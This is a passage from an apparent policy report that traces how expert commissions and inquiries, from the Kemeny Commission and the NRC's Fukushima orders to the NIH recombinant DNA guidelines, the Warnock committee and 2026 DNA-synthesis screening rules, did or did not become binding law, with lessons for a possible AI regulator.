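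The Robb-Silberman Commission was a panel of this kind that did lead to reform. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the American search for weapons in Iraq, told the Senate that the pre-war intelligence had been wrong. President George W. Bush had resisted an independent investigation, but within ten days he appointed a commission under Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge appointed by Ronald Reagan. Its report was due in March 2005, almost five months after the presidential election. Its brief covered the intelligence agencies' work but not how the administration had used it to argue for war.

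Those terms suggest that Bush wanted to get past the election. But the commission found that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraqi weapons, and in June 2005 the White House accepted nearly all of its 74 recommendations, including a new national security service inside the FBI, which Tama's interviewees credited to the commission.

The commission became only partly independent of Bush, who had excluded his own conduct from its mandate, and the burden of the reforms fell on the agencies. The case shows that a panel appointed to relieve pressure can still bring about change, particularly when the president does not bear the burden.

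Politicians often create crisis commissions to escape pressure, so Tama's finding that these commissions led to more reform than agenda commissions suggests that this was not due to chance. But he measured whether a crisis had occurred, not politicians' motives, so the finding cannot show that those motives made the difference.

*Fixing the national security state*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis on the Columbia space shuttle disaster investigation and the Iraq Study Group, offers an explanation of how panels gain independence. According to the thesis, a commission's credibility comes less from its members' standing than from the errors it uncovers and makes public, and an aggressive professional staff makes this possible. Even then, agencies resist, and reform is usually only partial.

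This makes a runaway panel more likely after a disaster, when there are decisions to investigate and documents to demand. The automation commission had no such failure to expose. It could offer only analysis and advice, and Congress was free to use the parts it liked.

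## Nuclear power: findings turned into orders by an existing regulator

Unlike the automation commission, nuclear safety panels have usually been able to address their findings to an existing regulator, which can turn them into legal duties without waiting for new legislation. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five members the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Its record shows how much time such an agency can save, which matters for current proposals for an AI regulator. It also shows which recommendations the agency does not adopt.

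### How the NRC binds reactor operators

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may run a power reactor without a licence. The NRC can impose duties on operators in three ways:

- A licence sets conditions for a particular plant. An operator that breaches them can face a fine or lose the licence.
- An order changes existing licences, and a single order can change all of them at once.
- A rule binds every operator and every future applicant, but it must normally go through public comment first.

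Orders are the fastest of these, because the NRC can make them effective immediately and hear objections later. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) gave operators 20 days to request a hearing. To suspend the order in the meantime, an operator had to argue that it rested on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

The NRC can also apply new standards to existing plants. The NRC's *Emergency Planning* (1980) relies on a 1979 appeals court ruling that Congress must have expected safety standards to change as knowledge of the hazards grew, and to apply to plants that already had licences. Without that power, the NRC could apply the lessons of an accident only to reactors not yet built.

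The main limit is cost. Under its "backfitting" rule, the NRC must ordinarily show that a new requirement for an existing plant is worth the cost. The test does not apply to requirements that the NRC considers necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. For those, according to the NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission on the Accident* (1989), it may not consider cost at all. Whether a panel's proposal becomes binding can therefore depend on whether the commissioners consider it necessary for adequate protection.

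### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation reduced the emergency water supply. It was the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, although the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the radioactive releases were too small to have detectable health effects.

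Two weeks later President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission (1979) reported on 30 October. It called for fundamental changes in the organisation and practices of the NRC and the nuclear industry, and "above all" in their attitudes. Its 44 recommendations included better training for operators, approved emergency plans before any new plant could open, and a single administrator in place of the five NRC commissioners.

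By then the NRC's staff had already written to the operators of all working reactors, in September 1979, giving them 30 days to commit to a list of new requirements (NRC, 1979). The letter was not an order, but the operators knew that the NRC could issue one. They had to provide an engineer on site who could assess an accident as it unfolded, instruments to track conditions inside the containment building, and a remotely controlled vent to release gas from the reactor's cooling system. Most of the list came from an internal task force, which had proposed 20 licensing requirements and three new rules.

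The Kemeny report cannot have caused these requirements, because they came before it, but the commission's existence may still have mattered. In the letter, the staff warned operators to expect more requirements once the presidential commission and other investigators had finished, so the staff knew that outsiders would soon judge their work. Nothing in the letter shows that this made the staff move faster.

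In 1980 the NRC gathered the lessons of the accident into an action plan, followed by a list of specific requirements for operators. The agency's ten-year review overstates the Kemeny commission's role in originating the requirements when it calls the commission's recommendations the principal basis for the plan. The same review acknowledges that the plan drew on many studies, and some of its technical requirements had already appeared in the September letter. By then the NRC's commissioners also had staff proposals on operator training before them.

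#### Emergency planning

The Kemeny commission had more influence on the emergency planning rule, although the NRC began to reconsider its policy in June 1979 and published its first proposal on 19 September, again before the Kemeny report. It published a second, broader proposal in December and the final rule on 19 August 1980, less than ten months after the report. The rule took effect on 3 November, according to a letter from Cutchin, a lawyer for the NRC's staff.

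The rule made a plant's licence depend on emergency plans for both the site and the surrounding area. Operators had to submit state and local plans as well as their own, and be able to alert the public quickly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would assess the state and local plans, and the NRC would make the final judgment. If the NRC found serious deficiencies at a working plant and nobody corrected them within four months, it would decide whether to shut the plant down.

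The Kemeny Commission had asked that new licences require approved state emergency plans and that FEMA have a larger role. The NRC adopted both proposals and extended the planning requirement to plants already in operation. But Congress was moving in the same direction too. Its 1980 law authorising the NRC's budget included provisions on emergency planning, and the agency's lawyers checked the rule against them. The Kemeny Commission therefore looks like one of several influences on a rule that was already coming.

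The rule had practical effects. During the comment period, some critics objected that it would give state and local governments a veto over nuclear plants. Suffolk County in New York later refused to take part in emergency planning for the new Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that the area could not be evacuated safely. The dispute lasted for years, and in 1989 the owner agreed to hand over the completed plant, which never operated commercially, to the state for closure.

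#### The industry's own inspectors

The Kemeny Commission also urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) now does. Mattson (1979), in *August 17, 1979 Meeting With Industry Representatives*, reported to the NRC's commissioners that four industry groups had announced the institute on 28 June, four months before Kemeny reported. By August its planners expected a staff of about 200. They also expected companies to have to be members to join a mutual insurance plan against the cost of future accidents, which would give them a financial reason to submit to inspection. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, describes the recommendation before the founding of INPO, which makes INPO look like a result of the recommendation.

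INPO's work generally developed alongside the NRC's requirements, but in training it took the place of a binding rule for several years. The Kemeny Commission wanted the regulator to accredit training institutions. In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training, and in 1985 the agency chose a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation programme. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required mandatory standards. The NRC adopted a binding training rule in 1993. It already had the power to write that rule, but did so only after an instruction from Congress and a lawsuit.

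INPO membership is still voluntary. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, but E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. The NRC's requirements apply to them whether or not they join.

#### The recommendation that needed Congress

The Kemeny Commission's most ambitious proposal was to replace the five-member NRC with a single administrator serving at the President's pleasure. The NRC could not do this under its existing powers, and four of its five commissioners opposed it. Carter instead sent Congress a plan in March 1980 that strengthened the chairman but kept the other commissioners. He spoke of "preserving the advantages of the Commission form" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan* (Carter, 1980).

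Most NRC commissioners thought even this plan went too far. *Statement of John F. Ahearne* presents their view that it would make the agency's structure worse, though Ahearne, then the chairman, disagreed. The plan became law because Congress did not disapprove it. In 1988 the Senate passed a bill to put a single administrator in charge of the agency, but the House did not act on it, and the NRC still has five seats.

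Two other Kemeny proposals were adopted only in weaker form. The commission wanted a permanent body outside the NRC to oversee nuclear safety. Carter created an oversight body by executive order in March 1980, but it lasted only until it reported in July 1981. The commission also wanted the NRC's scientific advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to be able to start a rulemaking. The NRC instead promised in a 1981 regulation to answer the committee's rulemaking requests in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal, a response few expert panels can compel.

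### Fukushima: eight months to the orders, eight years to the rule

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off almost all electrical power at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan. Operators could no longer cool three reactors, and the fuel inside was damaged. Twelve days later the NRC told its staff to set up a task force to review American rules (Borchardt 2011, *Near-Term Report and Recommendations for Agency Actions Following the Events in Japan*). The Near-Term Task Force consisted of senior agency staff, so it was not an expert commission, but like one, it studied a disaster and proposed reforms.

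The task force reported on 12 July 2011 and made 12 general recommendations. It saw no imminent danger at American plants. Its main concern was that the rules did not explicitly deal with events worse than those a plant's designers had planned for. The staff then consulted the industry and the public, and sorted the proposals into three tiers by urgency and readiness.

On 12 March 2012, eight months after the report, the NRC issued its orders. The most important order required every plant to be able to cool its fuel without its permanent alternating-current power supply. Each operator had to plan for three phases. In the first, the plant would rely on equipment already installed. In the second, staff would connect portable equipment kept on site. In the third, outside help would sustain cooling indefinitely. Operating plants had to comply by the end of 2016 at the latest.

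Another order required reliable water-level gauges in the pools that hold used fuel. A third, the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2012), applied to boiling water reactors with containment designs like those at Fukushima. On the same day, the NRC also demanded that operators re-examine their earthquake and flood hazards and report the results before it decided what each plant should do about them.

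The NRC avoided the cost test by declaring that the main order was necessary for adequate protection. This was a bold use of the exemption, since the same order described an accident like Fukushima as unlikely in the United States. The agency reasoned that Fukushima had revealed that an extreme natural event could disable several reactors at one site together. Within about five months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, it had ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, but it had assumed that an attack would damage only part of one reactor unit.

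In December 2011, during the same eight months, the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute proposed FLEX, a plan based on portable equipment. The NRC acknowledged that outside comments led it towards a more flexible requirement than the task force had envisaged. That may have made the order easier to carry out, and it also gave the regulated companies a large part in designing their own obligation.

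#### What the rule left out

An order binds only the licence holders it names, so the NRC needed a rule to cover future applicants. It proposed one in November 2015 and published the final version on 9 August 2019, 97 months after the task force reported. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) estimated the rule's extra cost at only about $110,000 per site, mainly because operators had already done most of the work under the orders.

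The commissioners removed several of the staff's proposals from the rule. In 2015 they took out a requirement for plants to maintain guidelines for managing severe accidents, though the industry continued to follow the guidelines voluntarily. A later NRC draft of the final rule still contained provisions for an integrated emergency response, including command and control and drills, but the published rule did not. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two against requiring plants to protect their emergency equipment from earthquakes and floods at the levels in the updated estimates. The majority thought the staff had not justified the added requirements under the backfitting rule. Jeff Baran, one of the dissenters, objected that plants could go on preparing for hazards calculated decades earlier.

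The majority had grounds for its decision, since the orders were already in force and the agency could still impose further measures on individual plants where the new estimates revealed a problem. But the NRC had made operators collect better information about their hazards and then declined to write a general rule that used it. Of the five commissioners in office when the orders went out, only Kristine Svinicki remained in 2019. If the NRC had relied on rulemaking alone, the industry would have had no new binding duties for eight years, and a different group of commissioners would have decided how many to impose.

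### Japan: a law before the inquiry's report

Japan could not rely on its existing regulator to apply the lessons of Fukushima, because the regulator itself needed reform. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it had no clear legal power to make old plants meet new standards. Japan needed legislation before anyone could do what the NRC had done with an order.

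The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up an independent inquiry in late 2011 under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former government science adviser. Its report, published on 5 July 2012, called the Fukushima disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company. The Diet had already passed the law creating a new Nuclear Regulation Authority on 20 June.

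The report therefore did not cause the law, and lawmakers did not wait for it. The cabinet had sent its own bill to the Diet in January 2012. Opposition parties wanted a more independent agency, and the two sides reached a compromise in June. The inquiry may still have influenced the debate, since it held public hearings while the parties negotiated. The Diet also included a clause in the law that called for a review of the new arrangements within three years in light of the inquiry's findings.

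The new authority opened in September 2012. The same law allowed it to apply new standards to existing reactors, and its safety standards took effect in July 2013, a year after Kurokawa's report. The drawback of passing the law first was that the Diet fixed the agency's structure before it had the fullest account of why the old one failed. But the old agency's weaknesses were plain by early 2012, and the review clause allowed lawmakers to correct mistakes.

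### Nuclear waste: proposals that only Congress could carry out

The Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future reported on 26 January 2012, within two months of the NRC's Fukushima orders. It had strong political credentials. Its chairmen were Lee Hamilton, a Democrat and former vice-chairman of the 9/11 Commission, and Brent Scowcroft, who had been national security adviser to two Republican presidents.

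The commission considered where to put the used fuel from American reactors. Congress made the federal government responsible for disposing of the fuel in 1982, and in 1987 restricted the search for a permanent site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada fought the choice. President Obama's administration abandoned the project and in January 2010 asked for a commission to recommend a new approach.

The commission proposed seeking sites with the consent of the affected communities, creating a new organisation to manage the waste, and giving that organisation reliable access to the fees that nuclear utilities had paid for disposal. It also wanted work to begin promptly on central storage sites. The Department of Energy could ask communities whether they were interested, but it could not change the law that named Yucca Mountain, set up the new organisation or release the fees.

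Senators introduced bills based on these proposals in 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2019, but none passed. In 2018 the House voted by a large majority to revive the Yucca Mountain project instead, but the Senate did not take up the bill. Since the 2021 budget, Congress has funded the Department of Energy to plan storage with the consent of local communities. By the start of 2026, 14 years after the report, Congress had enacted none of the commission's central proposals.

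It is not clear that the commission took the place of legislation, because Congress had been deadlocked over Yucca Mountain before the commission existed and no alternative law was close to passing. But the administration could point to the commission while it stopped carrying out an existing law. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume its review of the Yucca Mountain licence application, because Congress had never cancelled the project. The NRC completed its safety evaluation but has not decided whether to grant the licence. Taxpayers have paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages because the government did not collect their spent fuel on time.

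The existing regulator, the NRC, made no difference here because its power was over operators. It could make a company store its waste safely, but it could not choose a national site or spend the disposal fees. The single-administrator proposal had faced the same obstacle.

### The 1957 accident study and the Price-Anderson Act

Congress can also pass a law quickly after an expert study, particularly when an industry wants it. In the mid-1950s American companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because an accident could ruin them, and insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant. Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson introduced bills in 1956 to limit the companies' liability, but Congress did not pass them that year.

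Congress's atomic energy committee wanted to know how bad a nuclear accident could be, so the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had Brookhaven National Laboratory estimate the consequences. The study, WASH-740, appeared in March 1957. In the worst case it considered, an accident near a large city would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The study treated such an accident as extremely unlikely.

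The Price-Anderson Act became law on 2 September 1957, just over five months later. Operators of large plants had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, and the government would cover up to another $500 million. Liability was capped at that total of $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage in the study's worst case. If that accident had happened, the public would have borne most of the loss.

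The bills came before the study, which strengthened the case for them by showing that no insurer could cover the risk. The study did not lead Congress to impose technical standards to make reactors safer. The same figures could have supported a much higher limit on liability, or a requirement to build reactors far from cities, but the companies had asked for protection from liability and Congress granted it.

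The Atomic Energy Commission had the study updated in 1964 and 1965, after reactors had grown much larger. The new estimates were far worse, with up to 45,000 deaths, and the agency did not publish them. Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act in 1965, and the public did not see the update until 1973. A standing agency with its own experts can act on a finding sooner than a legislature, but it can also withhold it, which is one reason to value a commission that has to publish its report.

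### Months from report to rule

The intervals below run from the publication of each report to the first major binding measure connected with it, with the later Fukushima rule added for comparison. A short interval does not prove that the report influenced the measure.

| Report | Binding measure | Who had to act | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740, March 1957 | Price-Anderson Act, September 1957 | Congress | About 5 months |
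| Kemeny Commission, October 1979 | Emergency planning rule, August 1980 | NRC | Just under 10 months |
| Near-Term Task Force, July 2011 | Orders to all reactor operators, March 2012 | NRC | 8 months |
| Near-Term Task Force, July 2011 | Final rule, August 2019 | NRC | 97 months |
| Japanese parliamentary inquiry, July 2012 | Law creating a new regulator, June 2012 | Diet | Law passed 15 days before the report |
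| Blue Ribbon Commission, January 2012 | None on its central proposals by the start of 2026 | Congress | 168 months without a law |

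## Biotechnology: voluntary guidelines as a bridge to law or a replacement for it

The NRC could act on its panels' findings because it already licensed every reactor operator. In the early 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, no agency licensed genetics laboratories. The American government paid for much of the biologists' research and could attach conditions to its money, but these would not bind companies that took none.

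### Recombinant DNA in the United States

In 1973 biologists at a research meeting asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to look into the risks of their own experiments. Many of these used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and the biologists feared that an altered strain might spread disease or resist antibiotics. The academy turned to a panel led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist.

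In July 1974 the panel published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and the second as combining such DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. Researchers appear to have respected the pause, although nobody could punish those who did not.

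About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. They lifted most of it and agreed that the strength of the precautions should match the estimated risk, a principle that *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out. The precautions included physical barriers, such as airlocks and special ventilation, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

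The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had already set up an advisory committee to turn such ideas into detailed instructions. NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the guidelines in June 1976. Asilomar and the NIH committee did the work of an expert commission, though neither was one in the strict sense, since scientists organised the conference and the committee was permanent.

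The guidelines at first bound only NIH-funded research, according to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. Other federal agencies soon required their own grant holders to comply. Researchers who depended on grants faced a real penalty for breaking the guidelines. In 1981 the NIH withdrew some of the funding of Martin Cline, a Los Angeles researcher who had tried gene therapy on patients abroad without approval.

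*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that some critics at the NIH's public hearing objected that the guidelines would not reach privately funded work, while others wanted more public representation. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who worked with recombinant DNA, warned that people might think the scientists who wrote the guidelines had a stake in their recommendations.

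#### Why the bills failed

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy" in private, according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*. The National Research Act of 1974 had created a commission on research with human subjects, and in 1975 Kennedy proposed another to study scientific breakthroughs, including recombinant DNA, but the bill failed. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research directly, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

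Two of the recombinant DNA bills got through committee. Kennedy's bill, which the Senate committee approved in July 1977, would have created a new national body to regulate the research. The House bill, which two committees approved in the spring of 1978, was more modest. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman's discussion paper for the House subcommittee in charge, describes it as a two-year interim measure that would extend the guidelines' safety requirements to every public and private laboratory. Neither bill reached a floor vote.

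The relevant committees in both chambers had majorities for some kind of law, but the chambers could not agree on a bill. One obstacle was preemption, the displacement of state and local law by federal law. The House bill had a strong preemption clause, but Kennedy wanted towns to be free to set stricter standards than federal ones, and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* suggests that his position was one reason for the confusion. Universities cared a great deal about the clause because they feared a different set of rules in every town. A Harvard lobbyist drafted a version of the House bill at the request of the committee's chairman.

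Scientists also turned against legislation. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, regretted supporting the pause and campaigned against any law. In June 1977, at the annual meeting where scientists had raised the alarm four years earlier, 137 scientists signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to regulation, reports that by April of that year Berg, Curtiss and other originators of the guidelines had concluded they had greatly overstated the danger. Kennedy backed away from his bill that September.

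#### Whether the guidelines replaced a law

The evidence that a law was otherwise likely is stronger here than in most cases where voluntary measures are said to have replaced legislation. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that federal legislation would eventually control the research, with its scope and strictness still unsettled. Time's *Doomsday*, from the same spring, referred to "impending federal legislation" that would also cover industry laboratories.

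Fredrickson also wanted the guidelines to take the place of a law. He thought statutes would be too rigid for a fast-moving science and that scientists would accept guidelines more readily. His staff had drafted the first of the twelve bills, but mainly to override local rules for a limited time. Once federal agencies had adopted the guidelines and most companies had promised to follow them, the remaining argument for a statute concerned a small number of private laboratories, which made it easier for legislators to let the bills die.

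Still, Congress had no bill under way for the guidelines to replace when the NIH began work on them. Congress became interested largely because the scientists had published their fears. The guidelines helped to stop a law that the same scientists had made likely, as did the preemption dispute and the new evidence. Any of the three alone might have been enough to block it.

The best defence of the outcome is that the risks proved smaller than feared. No experiment with *E. coli* had caused harm by January 1979, when the NIH began relaxing the guidelines. It did so repeatedly, and by July 1981 it had exempted most research with the weakened strain that about 80% of studies used. The National Library of Medicine's history reports that no experiment in three decades had accidentally produced a new epidemic germ. A strict permanent statute would have forced researchers to take costly precautions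 until Congress amended it.

That argument is stronger against Kennedy's bill than against the House bill. The House bill would have borrowed its standards from the NIH and expired after two years, at about the time the NIH was relaxing them, so Congress could have covered private laboratories without making an early mistake permanent. Experts also disagreed about whether the controls had become pointless. In 1981, two members of the NIH committee proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties, but the committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH money.

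It is less clear how far the guidelines bound companies. The National Library of Medicine says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. Johnson, writing at the time, describes industry's compliance as voluntary, and in 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson was still proposing that private laboratories be required at least to tell the government about their work. Johnson's account is probably more accurate for research, since the FDA's authority was over products.

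#### The 1986 Coordinated Framework

By the early 1980s companies wanted to release engineered organisms outdoors and sell products made with them. The Reagan White House decided that genetic engineering did not need its own statute. In June 1986 it published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture under existing laws on drugs, food, pesticides and plant pests.

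The framework itself imposed no duties, but the agencies used those older laws to make binding rules. In 1987 the Department of Agriculture began requiring a permit for field trials of engineered plants that might be plant pests. Private companies had to comply even if they had no federal grant.

Old laws are a weak basis for regulating biotechnology because legislators wrote them for other problems. In 2011 the U.S. Department of Agriculture decided that it could not regulate an engineered Kentucky bluegrass because the makers had not used genetic material from a plant pest. A similar grass made with a pest's DNA would have needed a permit, even if it posed the same risks.

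### Cambridge and Britain: binding rules for the same technique

The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, did not trust Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to police themselves. In the summer of 1976 he took the dispute to the city council, warning that something "could crawl out of the laboratory". At the council's request, the universities suspended the riskier experiments while a review board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977, against Vellucci's wishes, the council passed an ordinance that let the work resume under standards that Time called only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

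The process took about seven months. The board's advice was close to what the NIH's experts had already recommended, so the council mainly added legal force. Its ordinance covered every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Residents also had a say in rules about their own neighbourhood, which the critics at the NIH hearing had asked for. The ordinance did not drive the industry away. Biogen opened laboratories in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, though its two major research universities explain much of that.

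Britain arrived at a national rule through two expert panels. In July 1974 the government appointed a working party under the botanist Lord Ashby, which advised in January 1975 that the research should continue with precautions. A second working party, under Sir Robert Williams, the head of the Public Health Laboratory Service, reported in August 1976. It supplied a code of practice and proposed that a central advisory group examine each experiment and that laboratories be legally required to report their plans.

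The government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group within months. Laboratories sent it their proposals voluntarily for about a year and a half. From August 1978, the Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations required anyone planning such work to notify the group and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator.

British ministers could regulate the research without a new Act of Parliament because the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 let them make regulations for all kinds of workplaces, including university laboratories. American officials had also searched their existing laws, but in 1977 an interagency committee concluded that none of them would cover all the research. They therefore needed Congress to pass a new law, and there they faced the dispute over preemption.

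The British regulations also address Fredrickson's worry about rigidity. They made notification mandatory but left the detailed precautions to the advisory group, which could relax them as evidence came in without a change to the law. The House bill, which relied on the NIH's standards, had a similar design.

### Human embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. IVF left doctors with spare embryos, and no law governed what they could do with them. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee was an agenda commission, since there had been no disaster.

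In July 1984 the committee recommended a statutory authority to license fertility clinics and embryo research, and a criminal ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Three of the 16 members opposed embryo research altogether. In November 1990 Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which followed the main recommendations closely.

Another of the Warnock committee's proposals, a ban on commercial surrogacy agencies, became law within a year. In January 1985 newspapers gave heavy coverage to a baby whose mother had been paid to carry her for another couple, and by July Parliament had passed the ban. Few politicians wanted to defend the agencies, so the scandal was enough for the ban to pass.

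Legislating on embryo research was much harder. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from the Unionist MP Enoch Powell that would have banned it. The bill ran out of time, but ministers now knew that the Commons might reject the regulated research that Warnock had proposed. They issued a consultation paper in 1986 and a detailed plan in 1987, and introduced a bill only in late 1989. To avoid splitting their party, they let MPs vote as they wished on two alternative clauses, one that allowed research on embryos up to 14 days old and one that prohibited it.

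In the meantime, the Medical Research Council, a public funding body, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. It inspected clinics, approved research projects and applied the 14-day limit. It could withdraw its approval but had no legal power to close a clinic. In 1989 it renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority to remind ministers that they had promised a statute.

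The interim body contributed to the law by trying out inspection and licensing, so the new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, did not have to invent them when it began licensing in 1991. It also gave supporters of research five years of evidence that scientists would respect the limit. Patients and researchers campaigned for research during the same years, and days before the decisive vote in April 1990, doctors reported pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid serious inherited disease. The Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research.

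A law passed in 1985 would quite possibly have banned embryo research, so the six-year delay changed the law's contents as well as its date and was not all lost time. Opponents of embryo research can fairly see the interim body as a way to let the practice become established before Parliament decided. Supporters can reply that Parliament still had a free choice in 1990, and that by then MPs knew much more about what they were choosing.

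The British case differed from that of the NIH guidelines mainly in what researchers stood to gain from a law. British embryo researchers faced repeated attempts to ban their work outright, and a statute would protect them. American geneticists faced no such threat once the fears had faded, and could do better without a statute. Britain's voluntary controls served as a bridge to law largely because the people who ran them wanted one.

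### The American report on human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel he had created in 1995, ninety days to advise him on human cloning, and in March he barred the use of federal money for it. In June the commission recommended a federal law against any attempt to create a child by cloning, in public or private laboratories. The law would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

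Clinton sent Congress a bill at once, and almost nobody there defended the cloning of babies. The dispute was over cloning embryos for research, which opponents of abortion also wanted to ban and which patient groups and many scientists wanted to protect. In February 1998, supporters of a broad ban got only 42 of the 60 Senate votes they needed to end debate. The House passed a complete ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate passed neither that ban nor a narrower one.

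The commission reported quickly and asked for the narrow ban that almost everyone supported. The bill failed because each side refused to pass that ban without also winning the disputed one, so the commission did not cause the failure. Some states passed their own bans, and the FDA claimed authority over any attempt to clone a person. No one has credibly reported a cloned baby, so the lack of a federal law has done little visible harm so far.

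British legislators faced the same problem in November 2001, when a court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks. It could treat reproductive cloning separately because it had already settled the argument over embryo research and a licensing authority existed to handle the remaining questions.

### Risky pathogens and made-to-order DNA in 2026

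Fifty years after the NIH guidelines, the newest American controls on biological research still rely mostly on conditions attached to federal funding. The main exception is the Select Agent regulations, which bind anyone in the country who possesses certain dangerous germs and toxins. Congress laid the basis for them in 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and strengthened it in 2002, after anthrax letters killed five people.

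Expert advice has moved toward law more slowly without such an event. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a permanent federal panel, advised the government to find ways to oversee experiments that make germs more dangerous, regardless of who pays for them. The current policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for experiments that meet its definition of "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also report such work when others pay for it, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote, stopping all of this research would require a statute.

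The American Society for Microbiology also objected that the policy's broad definitions would impede work on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some scientists who favour tighter control think the wording is too vague, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports. If Congress had legislated instead, it would have had to debate the definitions in public, though it might not have made them clearer.

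The regulation of gene synthesis has followed a longer path from guidance towards law. Companies make DNA to order, and some customers might want the genes of a dangerous virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the controls from voluntary federal guidance in 2010 to a funding requirement under President Biden. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) directed agencies to require their grant holders to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump set that requirement aside in 2025 and ordered a replacement, which arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

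NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains how the new policy works:

- Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested.
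- They must report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Compliance affects payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

These penalties are much harsher than any the NIH threatened in 1976, but the boundary is the same, so a supplier with only private customers still has no obligation to screen. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, points out in the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) that an attacker could order many fragments of under 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy leaves out the desktop machines that laboratories already own. A statute could cover private customers and existing machines, but short fragments would remain a technical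 problem for whoever wrote the rules.

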